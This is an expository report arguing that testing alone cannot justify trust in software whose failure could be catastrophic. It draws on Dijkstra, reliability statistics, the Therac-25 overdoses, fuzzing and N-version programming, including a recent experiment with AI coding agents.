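# Testing, Debugging and Formal Verification for Software Whose Failure Could Be Catastrophic

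## The test-and-debug cycle and the case against relying on it alone

Software testing means running a program to find out whether it behaves as it should. Debugging means finding and fixing the mistake responsible when it does not. Programmers alternate between the two, often many times a day, and this is how people have come to trust most software in ordinary use. Another way to establish trust is formal verification, in which practitioners state mathematically what a program must do and then prove that it does so, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

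In 1949 Alan Turing asked how one could check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right", a line quoted in *Formal methods + AI*, an article by Galois, a company whose business is formal verification. Testing became the usual answer for most software because it is cheap and finds real mistakes. The dispute is about programs that fly aircraft or shut down reactors, where a single failure may cost more than the program was worth. For several decades some engineers have argued that no amount of testing and debugging can justify trust in such software, and that part of the justification must come from proof.

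Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper that established much of the field's vocabulary. The word "justifiably" is important because a program might be flawless without anyone being able to know it.

### Faults, failures and specifications

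In everyday use, "bug" can mean either a fault, which is a mistake in the program, or a failure, which is an occasion when the program behaves wrongly. Suppose a program averages temperature readings by adding them up and dividing by how many there are, and its author never considered an empty list. The fault is there from the start, but the program can run for years before it fails, when every sensor drops out at once and it divides by zero and stops.

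Avižienis and colleagues place a third term, error, between fault and failure. A fault lies dormant until some input activates it and produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches a person or another machine outside the system. Many errors never get that far, since the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center point out that software, unlike physical parts, does not wear out. A program fails when it receives an input that its author handled incorrectly.

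A test is one deliberate run of a program, in which the tester supplies an input and observes the output. The test oracle is whatever determines whether that output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the example of a program that squares its input, where the oracle is the rule that the output equals the input times itself. Real oracles are seldom this simple. An earlier version of the same program can serve as one, and so can a crash, since hardly any program should crash. But Barr and colleagues report that in most industrial testing, the tester has no automatic oracle and must check the behaviour by hand.

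The best oracle would be a specification, an exact and usually mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. Part of the specification for a compression program might be that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A proof here is a chain of logical steps from an exact description of the program and the machine it runs on to the conclusion that the program meets its specification.

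A specification can itself be wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues count the resulting misbehaviour as failure too. In a report on dependable software, a committee of the US National Academies distinguished specifications from requirements. Requirements concern the physical world, such as the dose a radiotherapy machine must deliver, while a specification concerns only the signals the software receives and sends. The committee judged that mistakes in working out requirements cause far more failures than code that departs from its specification, with security holes as the main exception. It also complained that reliable data on software failures hardly exist, so this judgement is informed expert opinion rather than a measurement.

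### One turn of the cycle

In the test-and-debug cycle, a tester runs the program on one input after another until it fails, a programmer finds and repairs the cause, and the tester starts again on fresh inputs. Butler and Finelli, who describe the process this way, treat its product as a series of slightly different programs, each hopefully failing less often than the last. But a repair can introduce a new fault, as Avižienis and colleagues note, so a careful team reruns its checks after every correction.

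Finding the cause of a failure is often the hard part, because a program may go wrong long before anyone can see it. The main debugging techniques are all meant to shorten that gap. An assertion is a line in the program stating a condition that should be true at that point, such as "the number of readings is greater than zero". If the condition is false, the program stops there and reports it, before the bad value can affect later calculations. Logging means having the program record what it does, which may be the only evidence when a failure happened on a customer's machine. A breakpoint is a mark at which a debugger (a tool for running programs under inspection) pauses the program so that the programmer can read its values and then run it a line at a time. Breakpoints work very well for failures that repeat on demand, but much less well when a failure depends on two events happening at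 the same instant, because pausing the program changes the timing and the failure may disappear.

Memory checkers detect mistakes that can otherwise leave no visible trace. In languages such as C and C++, a program can release a block of memory back to the system and then go on reading from it. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for a widely used checker, demonstrates this with a tiny program that reserves room for 100 integers, releases it, and then reads one of them. Without the checker, such a program may well return a plausible number and exit normally. Built with the checker, it halts at the bad read and reports which lines of code read, released and first reserved the memory, which nearly completes the diagnosis. However, the program typically runs at half its normal speed, and LLVM advises against including the checker in programs released to users because it could weaken their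 security. The checker therefore normally catches only the errors that occur during testing.

### What the cycle takes for granted

All this works only if three conditions hold.

The test-and-debug cycle works only if the failure occurs during testing, or during use limited enough that little is at stake. Some faults cause a failure every time the program receives the same input. Avižienis and colleagues call others "elusive" because their trigger is a rare combination of the program's internal state and outside requests, which can be very difficult to reproduce. They hold that most of the faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. This is roughly what one would expect, since testing has already removed the faults that are easier to reproduce.

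Somebody also has to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, observes that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share the same wrong assumption. His example is a hypothetical encryption library, rewritten by AI, that passes every test because its outputs are all correct. But the time it takes to produce them varies slightly with the digits of the secret key, and an attacker who measures those delays can learn about the key. Tests that only compare outputs with expected outputs can't detect this flaw.

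The test-and-debug cycle also requires that the damage from a failure be bearable and that someone be left to make the repair. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is unworkable for disasters that would end humanity or permanently cripple it, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. Very little software is dangerous on that scale, but smaller disasters can also do unbearable damage. After a fatal air crash, investigators can ground the fleet and correct the program, but the correction comes too late for the passengers who died.

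### Ordinary software and catastrophic software

For most programs the three conditions hold well enough. Millions of people use a word processor or a game, and between them they try nearly everything it commonly has to do. When it fails, the user is annoyed and restarts it, and the developer releases a repaired version over the internet within days or weeks.

The early rounds of the cycle also reduce failures sharply. Butler and Finelli reproduce figures from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who tracked how often programs failed as they removed faults one by one. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third, and less than 0.08% after the sixth. The more often a fault causes failures, the sooner testers run into it.

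Automation has strengthened the cycle further. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent the first twelve years of his career on formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification. He then moved to fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer built by one of his undergraduates found more than 50 bugs in mostly commercial compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips. Although he had wanted formal methods to win, he says that fuzzing "just works", including on systems of millions of lines. Galois, which sells verification, also grants that testing is enough for a program that recommends films from a vetted list.

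The test-and-debug cycle is not enough on its own for catastrophic software. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is about the same size as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger or so different in kind that the two cannot be measured on a common scale. Here, a program counts as catastrophic if its failure could kill people, spread to many machines, or do irreversible damage.

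Whether a program's failure could be catastrophic depends on its use. The same averaging routine could sit in a weather app and in a reactor's protection system, but the empty list would cause a disaster only in the reactor. Butler and Finelli's examples include industrial plants, aircraft, nuclear reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. They write that engineers have traditionally required such systems to have a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours.

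### The argument in six premises

The case for proof draws on several authors who stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. *Any set of runs leaves most of a program's behaviours unobserved.* This is the thought behind Edsger Dijkstra's famous remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. Engineers do not test every load on a bridge either, but a bridge that carries ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will carry fifteen. Software gives no such assurance, according to Holloway (1997), in *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods*. A small change in the input can flip several decisions inside the program and send it down an entirely different path, so results on tested inputs are a risky guide to the inputs in between.

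2. *For very low failure rates, the running time needed is unattainable.* One could give up on observing every behaviour and settle for statistics: run the program for long enough, under realistic conditions, and infer how rarely it fails. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure.

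3. *Some failures spread or cannot be undone, so they cannot serve as lessons.* Premise 2 concerns evidence gathered before release. The natural reply is to release the program, watch it closely and repair whatever goes wrong, and this premise closes off that reply for the programs in question.

4. *A proof covers every behaviour within its model.* The model is the mathematical description of the program and its machine. Inside it, de Moura writes, one proof covers every possible input and every "interleaving", meaning every order in which parts of a program that run at the same time can take their turns. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002), in *Cost Effective Use of Formal Methods in Verification and Validation*, thought that formal methods might be the only approach able to demonstrate that undesirable behaviour is absent.

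5. *What a proof leaves uncovered is smaller, or easier to examine, than what tests leave uncovered.* A proof still depends on the specification, the model of the hardware, any code outside the proof and the program that checks the proof. Together these are its trusted base. People can list its parts and study them one at a time, whereas nobody can list the behaviours that a set of tests happened to miss. De Moura's recommended proof checker is a few thousand lines long, short enough for a person to audit completely.

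6. *The cost is bearable where the stakes are high.* In 2002 Kuhn and colleagues described these methods as expensive and largely limited to high-risk areas such as security and safety. De Moura holds that AI is now making proof cheap enough to use far more widely. The premise needs less than that. It requires only that the cost be reasonable for software whose failure would be catastrophic.

If all six premises are true, then testing and debugging alone cannot justify trust in software whose failure could be catastrophic, and its makers should prove at least the properties on which lives or irreversible outcomes depend. Either half of the argument can fail without the other. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the sixth has no affordable way to justify trust, and should conclude that some programs should not go into service, or should do so only behind a simpler safeguard.

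Holloway, who also worked at NASA Langley, criticised an older version of this argument that he and his colleagues had been using. He counted fifteen propositions in it, four of which directly supported the conclusion. He thought three of these were plainly true. The fourth was that formal methods are the most promising way to avoid faults, and its only support was that they are the most rigorous way and that more rigour means more promise. He wrote that this begs the question. Premises 4 and 5 have to supply the missing reason, which is what the rigour achieves.

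He also thought it a mistake to base the case for formal methods on the failings of testing, since even the keenest defenders of testing still want to prevent faults. His own, much shorter argument was that true engineers use appropriate mathematics, and formal methods are the mathematics of software. This avoids the quarrel over testing but does little to help an engineer decide which programs warrant a proof.

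The National Academies committee held that testing by itself rarely establishes high dependability, but it was just as firm that nobody should call a system dependable without extensive testing, even after a mathematical proof of its correctness. A test exercises the whole system at once, including the hardware and surroundings, while a proof has to rely on assumptions about them.

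## What running a program can and cannot reveal

The usual support for the first premise is Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The remark comes from *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where Dijkstra drew it as a corollary to a more careful argument about a single piece of hardware.

### Too many inputs to try

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. A 27-bit number has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 pairs to multiply, or about 18 million billion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra worked out that trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

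Computers are now fast enough to test every input in this example. At a billion tests a second, one machine could try all 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand machines could do it in an afternoon. But a function of two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size today, has 2^128 possible inputs (about 3.4 × 10^38). At the same rate, testing them all would take one machine about 10^22 years and a million machines about 10^16 years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Most programs take in far more than two numbers, and each extra bit of input doubles the number of possible inputs.

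There are exceptions at the small end. As Hillel Wayne, who writes about software correctness, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, if a function has only finitely many inputs, then testing all of them proves it correct. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a fast computer can get through them in seconds. (This assumes that the result depends on nothing except the input, and that the tester has a dependable oracle.)

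Dijkstra also calculated how a program's size affects its chance of being correct. If a program has N components and each has a probability p of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. With a thousand components that are each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.99% each, it is about 90%. The formula treats the components as independent, which they rarely are, but it shows why a level of confidence that seems ample for one component is far too low for a large program.

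All of this applies to a tester who treats the program as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Dijkstra concluded that one should look inside. In an undated lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described studying a program's structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He hoped that for software this reasoning might eventually reduce the number of tests needed to zero. Testers also look inside programs, and the dispute is about how far their methods justify conclusions about inputs they haven't tried.

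### Why coverage does not close the gap

Testers usually look inside a program by measuring coverage. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that ran during the tests. Branch coverage, which is stricter, measures whether every decision in the program went each way at least once.

Tests can reach 100% line and branch coverage and still miss a division by zero. Suppose a program makes two decisions in a row. First, if a patient's record has no weight, the program sets the weight to zero. Second, if the user has requested the dose per kilogram, the program divides the dose by the weight. One test has a record with no weight and no request for the dose per kilogram. Another has a complete record and a request. Together these tests run every line and take both decisions both ways, but neither combines a missing weight with a request for the dose per kilogram, which makes the program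 divide by zero.

Testing every combination of decisions is usually impractical. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row make over a billion combinations, and a loop can add many more, because each number of passes through it is a different route through the program.

Even tests that cover every path through a program can miss faults, because the same path can work for one value and fail for another. The temperature-averaging routine adds up the values in a list and divides by their number, which fails only when the list is empty. The routine lacks a check for that case, and coverage can't reveal the omission because it measures only the code that exists.

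### Faults that depend on timing

In the programs discussed so far, a given input always leads to the same behaviour, but it may not when several parts of a program run at once and share data.

Suppose two tasks each add one to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each task reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7, but if both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the relative timing of the tasks. The period in which the error can occur may last a few billionths of a second, so the program can give the right answer thousands of times and later fail on the same input.

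The number of possible orders grows fast with the number of steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two tasks of fifty steps each in about 10^29. A tester normally can't control which order occurs, and repeating a test often just repeats the most common ones.

Such a failure can therefore disappear under a debugger. Pausing one task, or even adding a line of logging, may give the other time to finish its write, so the counter ends up correct.

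### Recognising a wrong answer

Even if a test makes the program go wrong, the tester still needs an oracle, a way to recognize the failure. Fuzzers mostly use crashes as their oracle, and these can reveal memory errors or failed assertions, as *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) explains. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a program that prints the wrong dose and keeps running.

Donaldson faced an extreme version of this oracle problem when he began testing compilers for shaders, the small programs that graphics chips run to draw images. The definitions of shader languages are deliberately loose about how precisely a chip must calculate, so that they can suit many different chips. A tester therefore has no single correct image to compare a shader's output with, and two chips may produce different images without either being at fault.

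Metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know what any one output should be. GraphicsFuzz used this method to test graphics compilers. It took a working shader, made variants with random changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as adding instructions that can never run, and ran them all on the same chip. The images they produced should have looked the same apart from small rounding differences. If one looked clearly different, the compiler had mistranslated something.

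GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver that Donaldson's group tried. But the method can only find faults that affect the original and a variant differently. If a compiler gets an operation wrong in the same way every time, the images will match even though they are all wrong. Donaldson describes the relations that such tests check as partial specifications. I think this is right, because a tester who wants to catch more kinds of wrong answer has to write down more of what the program should do.

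### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

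| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; the overdose had ruined her hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
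| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Became paralysed; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Uncertain; AECL measured 25,000 on reproducing the failure | Died of the overdose on 1 May |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April, already terminally ill with cancer |

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, which struck a target to produce the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against a wrong setup. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of that protection.

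At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again.

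The cause was a race condition. One task in the program stored the operator's mode and energy in a shared location. A second task read that location, looked up the beam settings and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds. This task should have checked for corrections throughout, but the program cleared the relevant flag too early, so the task stopped checking after the first short delay. A third task used the same shared location to position the turntable. If the operator made her correction within those 8 seconds, the turntable moved to its position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign of any check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

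After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second accident came four days later. This time the operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, kept trying until they could make the message appear by editing quickly. AECL's engineer still couldn't reproduce the failure until Hager told him that the editing had to be fast. An engineer typing carefully would never have seen it, even though a practised operator could trigger it in ordinary work.

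The same fault was present in the Therac-20. From the time a teaching centre in Chicago acquired one, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, eventually traced it to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The failures hurt nobody, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

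### A repair for the wrong cause

AECL had already tested and debugged the machine once, after the Hamilton accident. Its engineers could not reproduce that failure either, but they suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. They simulated a faulty switch, found some weaknesses, and changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread the position. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000), but admitted in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

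Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably in the software. Nobody could reproduce the original failure, so nobody could check that the repair had stopped it. The staff at Yakima were also misled by the claimed safety figure. Their machine was modified in early September 1985, and when a patient developed strange striped burns that winter, they looked for other explanations, including her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the machine could be responsible.

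In September 1985, a separate consultant recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. Such a device could have detected a wrong position whatever its cause, but AECL did not install one at the time.

The second Yakima accident, in January 1987, came from a different fault. While the machine was being set up, the program ran a routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable's position before treatment only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was stored in a single byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient. The machine fired its full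 beam with neither the X-ray target nor the beam-spreading equipment in place.

Leveson and Turner report that AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. A coverage report would not have revealed the fault, because the line that added one ran hundreds of times before each treatment, and the program both made the check and skipped it during normal operation. The failure occurred only when the counter reached a particular value at a particular moment.

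Defenders of testing can fairly object that AECL tested badly. Its quality assurance manager cited 2,700 hours of testing, but explained under questioning that this meant hours of use. AECL seems to have done very little testing of separate parts of the program, and a test that ran the counter routine 256 times could have exposed the overflow. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. When AECL later submitted results from tests of its repairs, an FDA reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite of what AECL claimed. The manager later said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

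Better testing would surely have helped, but Miller, an FDA official whom Leveson and Turner quote, thought it unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise instant. Miller noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. Leveson and Turner put more blame on the decision to rely on software without hardware backups than on either coding mistake. They also caution that the case is unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements.

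### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Attackers undermine any estimate of reliability drawn from ordinary use, because they deliberately look for dangerous inputs like the one the Tyler operator came across by accident.

Suppose a program fails on one ordinary input in a trillion and receives a million inputs a day. On average, it will fail about once in 2,700 years. But an attacker who discovers such an input can send it immediately and repeatedly to every machine that runs the program. The estimate may be accurate for the inputs that ordinary users supply, but it doesn't apply to inputs that someone has chosen because they cause failures.

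Donaldson and his colleagues found some bugs of this kind. A malicious web page, opened in Chrome on a Samsung Galaxy S6, could capture the contents of the user's other browser tabs. Another could crash a Windows 10 computer as soon as somebody visited it. Years of normal browsing might never have involved a shader that triggered either bug.

Fuzzing is a partial answer because it also tests inputs that ordinary users wouldn't supply. But attackers can run fuzzers too, and they need only one fault that the defenders have missed. This is one reason to keep newly discovered faults secret. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, keeps each report private for 90 days or until the project fixes the bug, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

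### What testing does well

Dijkstra was wrong to doubt that automatic generators of test cases would really help, at least for finding bugs. *Raise or Check?* (2026) recounts that in the early 1990s Miller and colleagues fed random strings of characters to 88 programs, and more than 24% of them crashed. Modern fuzzers use code coverage to do better than pure chance. The fuzzer alters an input slightly, runs the program and checks whether any new code ran. If so, it keeps that input and alters it further, gradually reaching deeper into the program.

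By August 2025, OSS-Fuzz was doing this for 1,320 projects, including programs far larger than anything most verification teams have attempted. It normally rebuilds each project once a day, looks for new failures and checks that old ones have not come back. *Does Programming Language Matter?* reports that OSS-Fuzz has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about 1.12 million of the service's fuzzing sessions, from 878 projects. Many of the bugs predated the fuzzing, so the fuzzers found a lot of them early. Coverage kept rising as fuzzing continued, and changes in coverage contributed to finding bugs. This suggests that continued fuzzing is worthwhile, but it also means that earlier sessions had left code unexplored. The code a fuzzer can reach depends heavily on the harness, a short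 piece of code that developers write to connect the fuzzer to their program.

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, there might be few left, or the fuzzer might be unable to trigger the remaining ones or to recognise the wrong answers they produce. Donaldson observes that the number of bugs found depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on how sophisticated the fuzzer is.

A more systematic argument for trusting tests is the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most defects show up in some small example. If so, testing every case up to a modest size will find most defects. Donaldson's group relied on this when they studied the rules of two languages for programming graphics chips, SPIR-V and WGSL. They wrote small mathematical models of the rules and used a tool called Alloy to search every example up to a chosen size. All the problems they found appeared in modest examples.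 After correcting them, the group searched well beyond the size at which the last problem had appeared and found no more.

Donaldson grants that a larger example could still break the rules. A search of every sequence of up to 200 passes, for instance, would have found nothing wrong with the Therac-25's counter. Programs contain many limits, such as the size of a byte or the capacity of a table, and a fault at a limit won't appear in examples that stay below it. Testers therefore try values at the limits they know about.

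In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Dan Luu, an engineer who spent seven and a half years designing and testing processors, argues more broadly that testing a system in one state can reveal something about its behaviour in others. He was replying to a paper's claim that such a test reveals nothing about any other state, which he agrees would be true of an unknowable black box but says is untrue in practice. His example is Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random C programs. When it finds a program that a compiler handles wrongly, engineers shrink that program step by step to isolate the cause, and the slightly different versions they try often expose a series of other bugs. Faults tend to occur near other faults, so a test can be informative about states close to the one it exercised.

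Luu also doubts that careful thought could replace tests, because a fast modern processor is too complicated to reason about informally and clever people make mistakes about things they consider obvious. He accepts that bugs are unavoidable in a system too complex to verify formally, so he objects more to unaided reasoning than to machine-checked proof.

The company Luu worked for relied mainly on testing, and he can recall only two bugs that customers found during his time there. One was a manufacturing defect with no real equivalent in software. The other was a logical fault in the part of the chip that manages its fast local memory, and it reached customers in samples. This impressive record is strong evidence that testing can produce very reliable products. But processors are well suited to testing because their designers have to state what each instruction should do, which gives testers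 a better oracle than most programs have. Luu is also counting from memory and including only bugs that customers noticed, so his total would omit faults that no customer triggered and faults that produced wrong results nobody questioned.

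## How much failure-free running would justify trust

A tester who cannot try every input can still estimate how often a program fails by running it on a sample of inputs, much as a manufacturer estimates the life of a light bulb by testing a sample of bulbs. According to premise 2, this does not work for software whose failure could be catastrophic, because the required failure rate is so low that nobody could run the program long enough to confirm it.

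### The calculation

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), and if the true rate is higher than λ, the probability is smaller still. To rule out every rate of λ or more at a confidence level of 1−α, the tester chooses t so that e^(−λt) = α, which gives

t = ln(1/α) / λ

To claim a given average time between failures with 99% confidence, a tester must run the program without failure for about 4.6 times that long, because α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6.

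| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours at 99% confidence | One copy | 10,000 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 46,000 | 5 years | 5 hours |
| 10^-6 | 4.6 million | 525 years | 19 days |
| 10^-8 | 460 million | 52,500 years | 5 years |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 52 years |

The last row is the best-known target in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

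Accepting less confidence hardly helps. At 95%, one copy would still have to run for about 342,000 years.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 99% confidence, in this classical sense, means that a program with too high a failure rate would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the test. It is easily mistaken for a 99% probability that this program is good enough.

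The formula also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in service, that the oracle catches every failure, and that nobody changes the program during the test. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute its assumption that the failure rate is constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours. If they are right, the table's last column is too generous, and premise 2 is stronger than the formula suggests.

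### Repairing the program along the way

Butler and Finelli's million-year wait for a first failure is for a single copy, and their target is ten times stricter than the one in the last row of the table. With ten copies, the first failure would take about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They say that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment, and that stopping at one failure would give very poor statistics anyway.

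Reliability growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how often the latest version will fail. They appear to avoid the need to observe the final version for long, because the tester can extrapolate from the trend.

Butler and Finelli tried it on the program whose first six repairs appeared earlier in this report. Its failure probability fell, on average, by a factor of about four with each repair. If the program took in ten inputs a second, it would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input to meet the target. Extending the trend, they found that it would reach that level after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding that fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the same experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All of these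 figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, their model put the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. By then the testers had removed most of the frequent faults. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running.

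A growth model also assumes that the last repair worked. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) considers this the most serious objection to using such models for safety-critical software, because one bad repair could make a program arbitrarily worse. His cautious alternative is to treat the repaired program as new and apply the formula only to the failure-free running since the repair.

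### Starting from near ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which begins with an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and revises them in the light of the test. They represented the initial belief by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

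((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an assessor who starts with almost no information about the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ failure-free hours, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

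An assessor can do better by starting with well-founded confidence in the software. But in one example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before testing, because the test adds almost nothing.

That confidence might come from the past record of the developers' methods. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure on the next project is therefore one in twelve. Even this is optimistic, because success here means achieving an ultra-low failure rate, and few projects have produced software that has run long enough to show that it did.

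### Several versions of one program

Engineers protect hardware with spare components, which rarely fail at the same time. N-version programming is an attempt to do the same for software. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

If the versions fail independently, the system is far more reliable than any one of them. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The chance that at least two fail on the same run is then about 3 × 10^-12. At one run per second, the system's probability of failure in an hour would be about 10^-8, and testers could feasibly support that figure by measuring each version separately. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

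Testing whether versions of a program fail independently runs into the same problem as testing a single version, because the failures that matter are too rare to observe. Suppose two versions each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but a shared weakness makes them do so once in 10 million. A century of continuous testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

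Researchers can test whether less reliable programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson published such a test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a Pascal program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs, counting a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. The versions were very reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

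Different versions of a program tend to fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder to handle than others. When one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so another version is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many shared one geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

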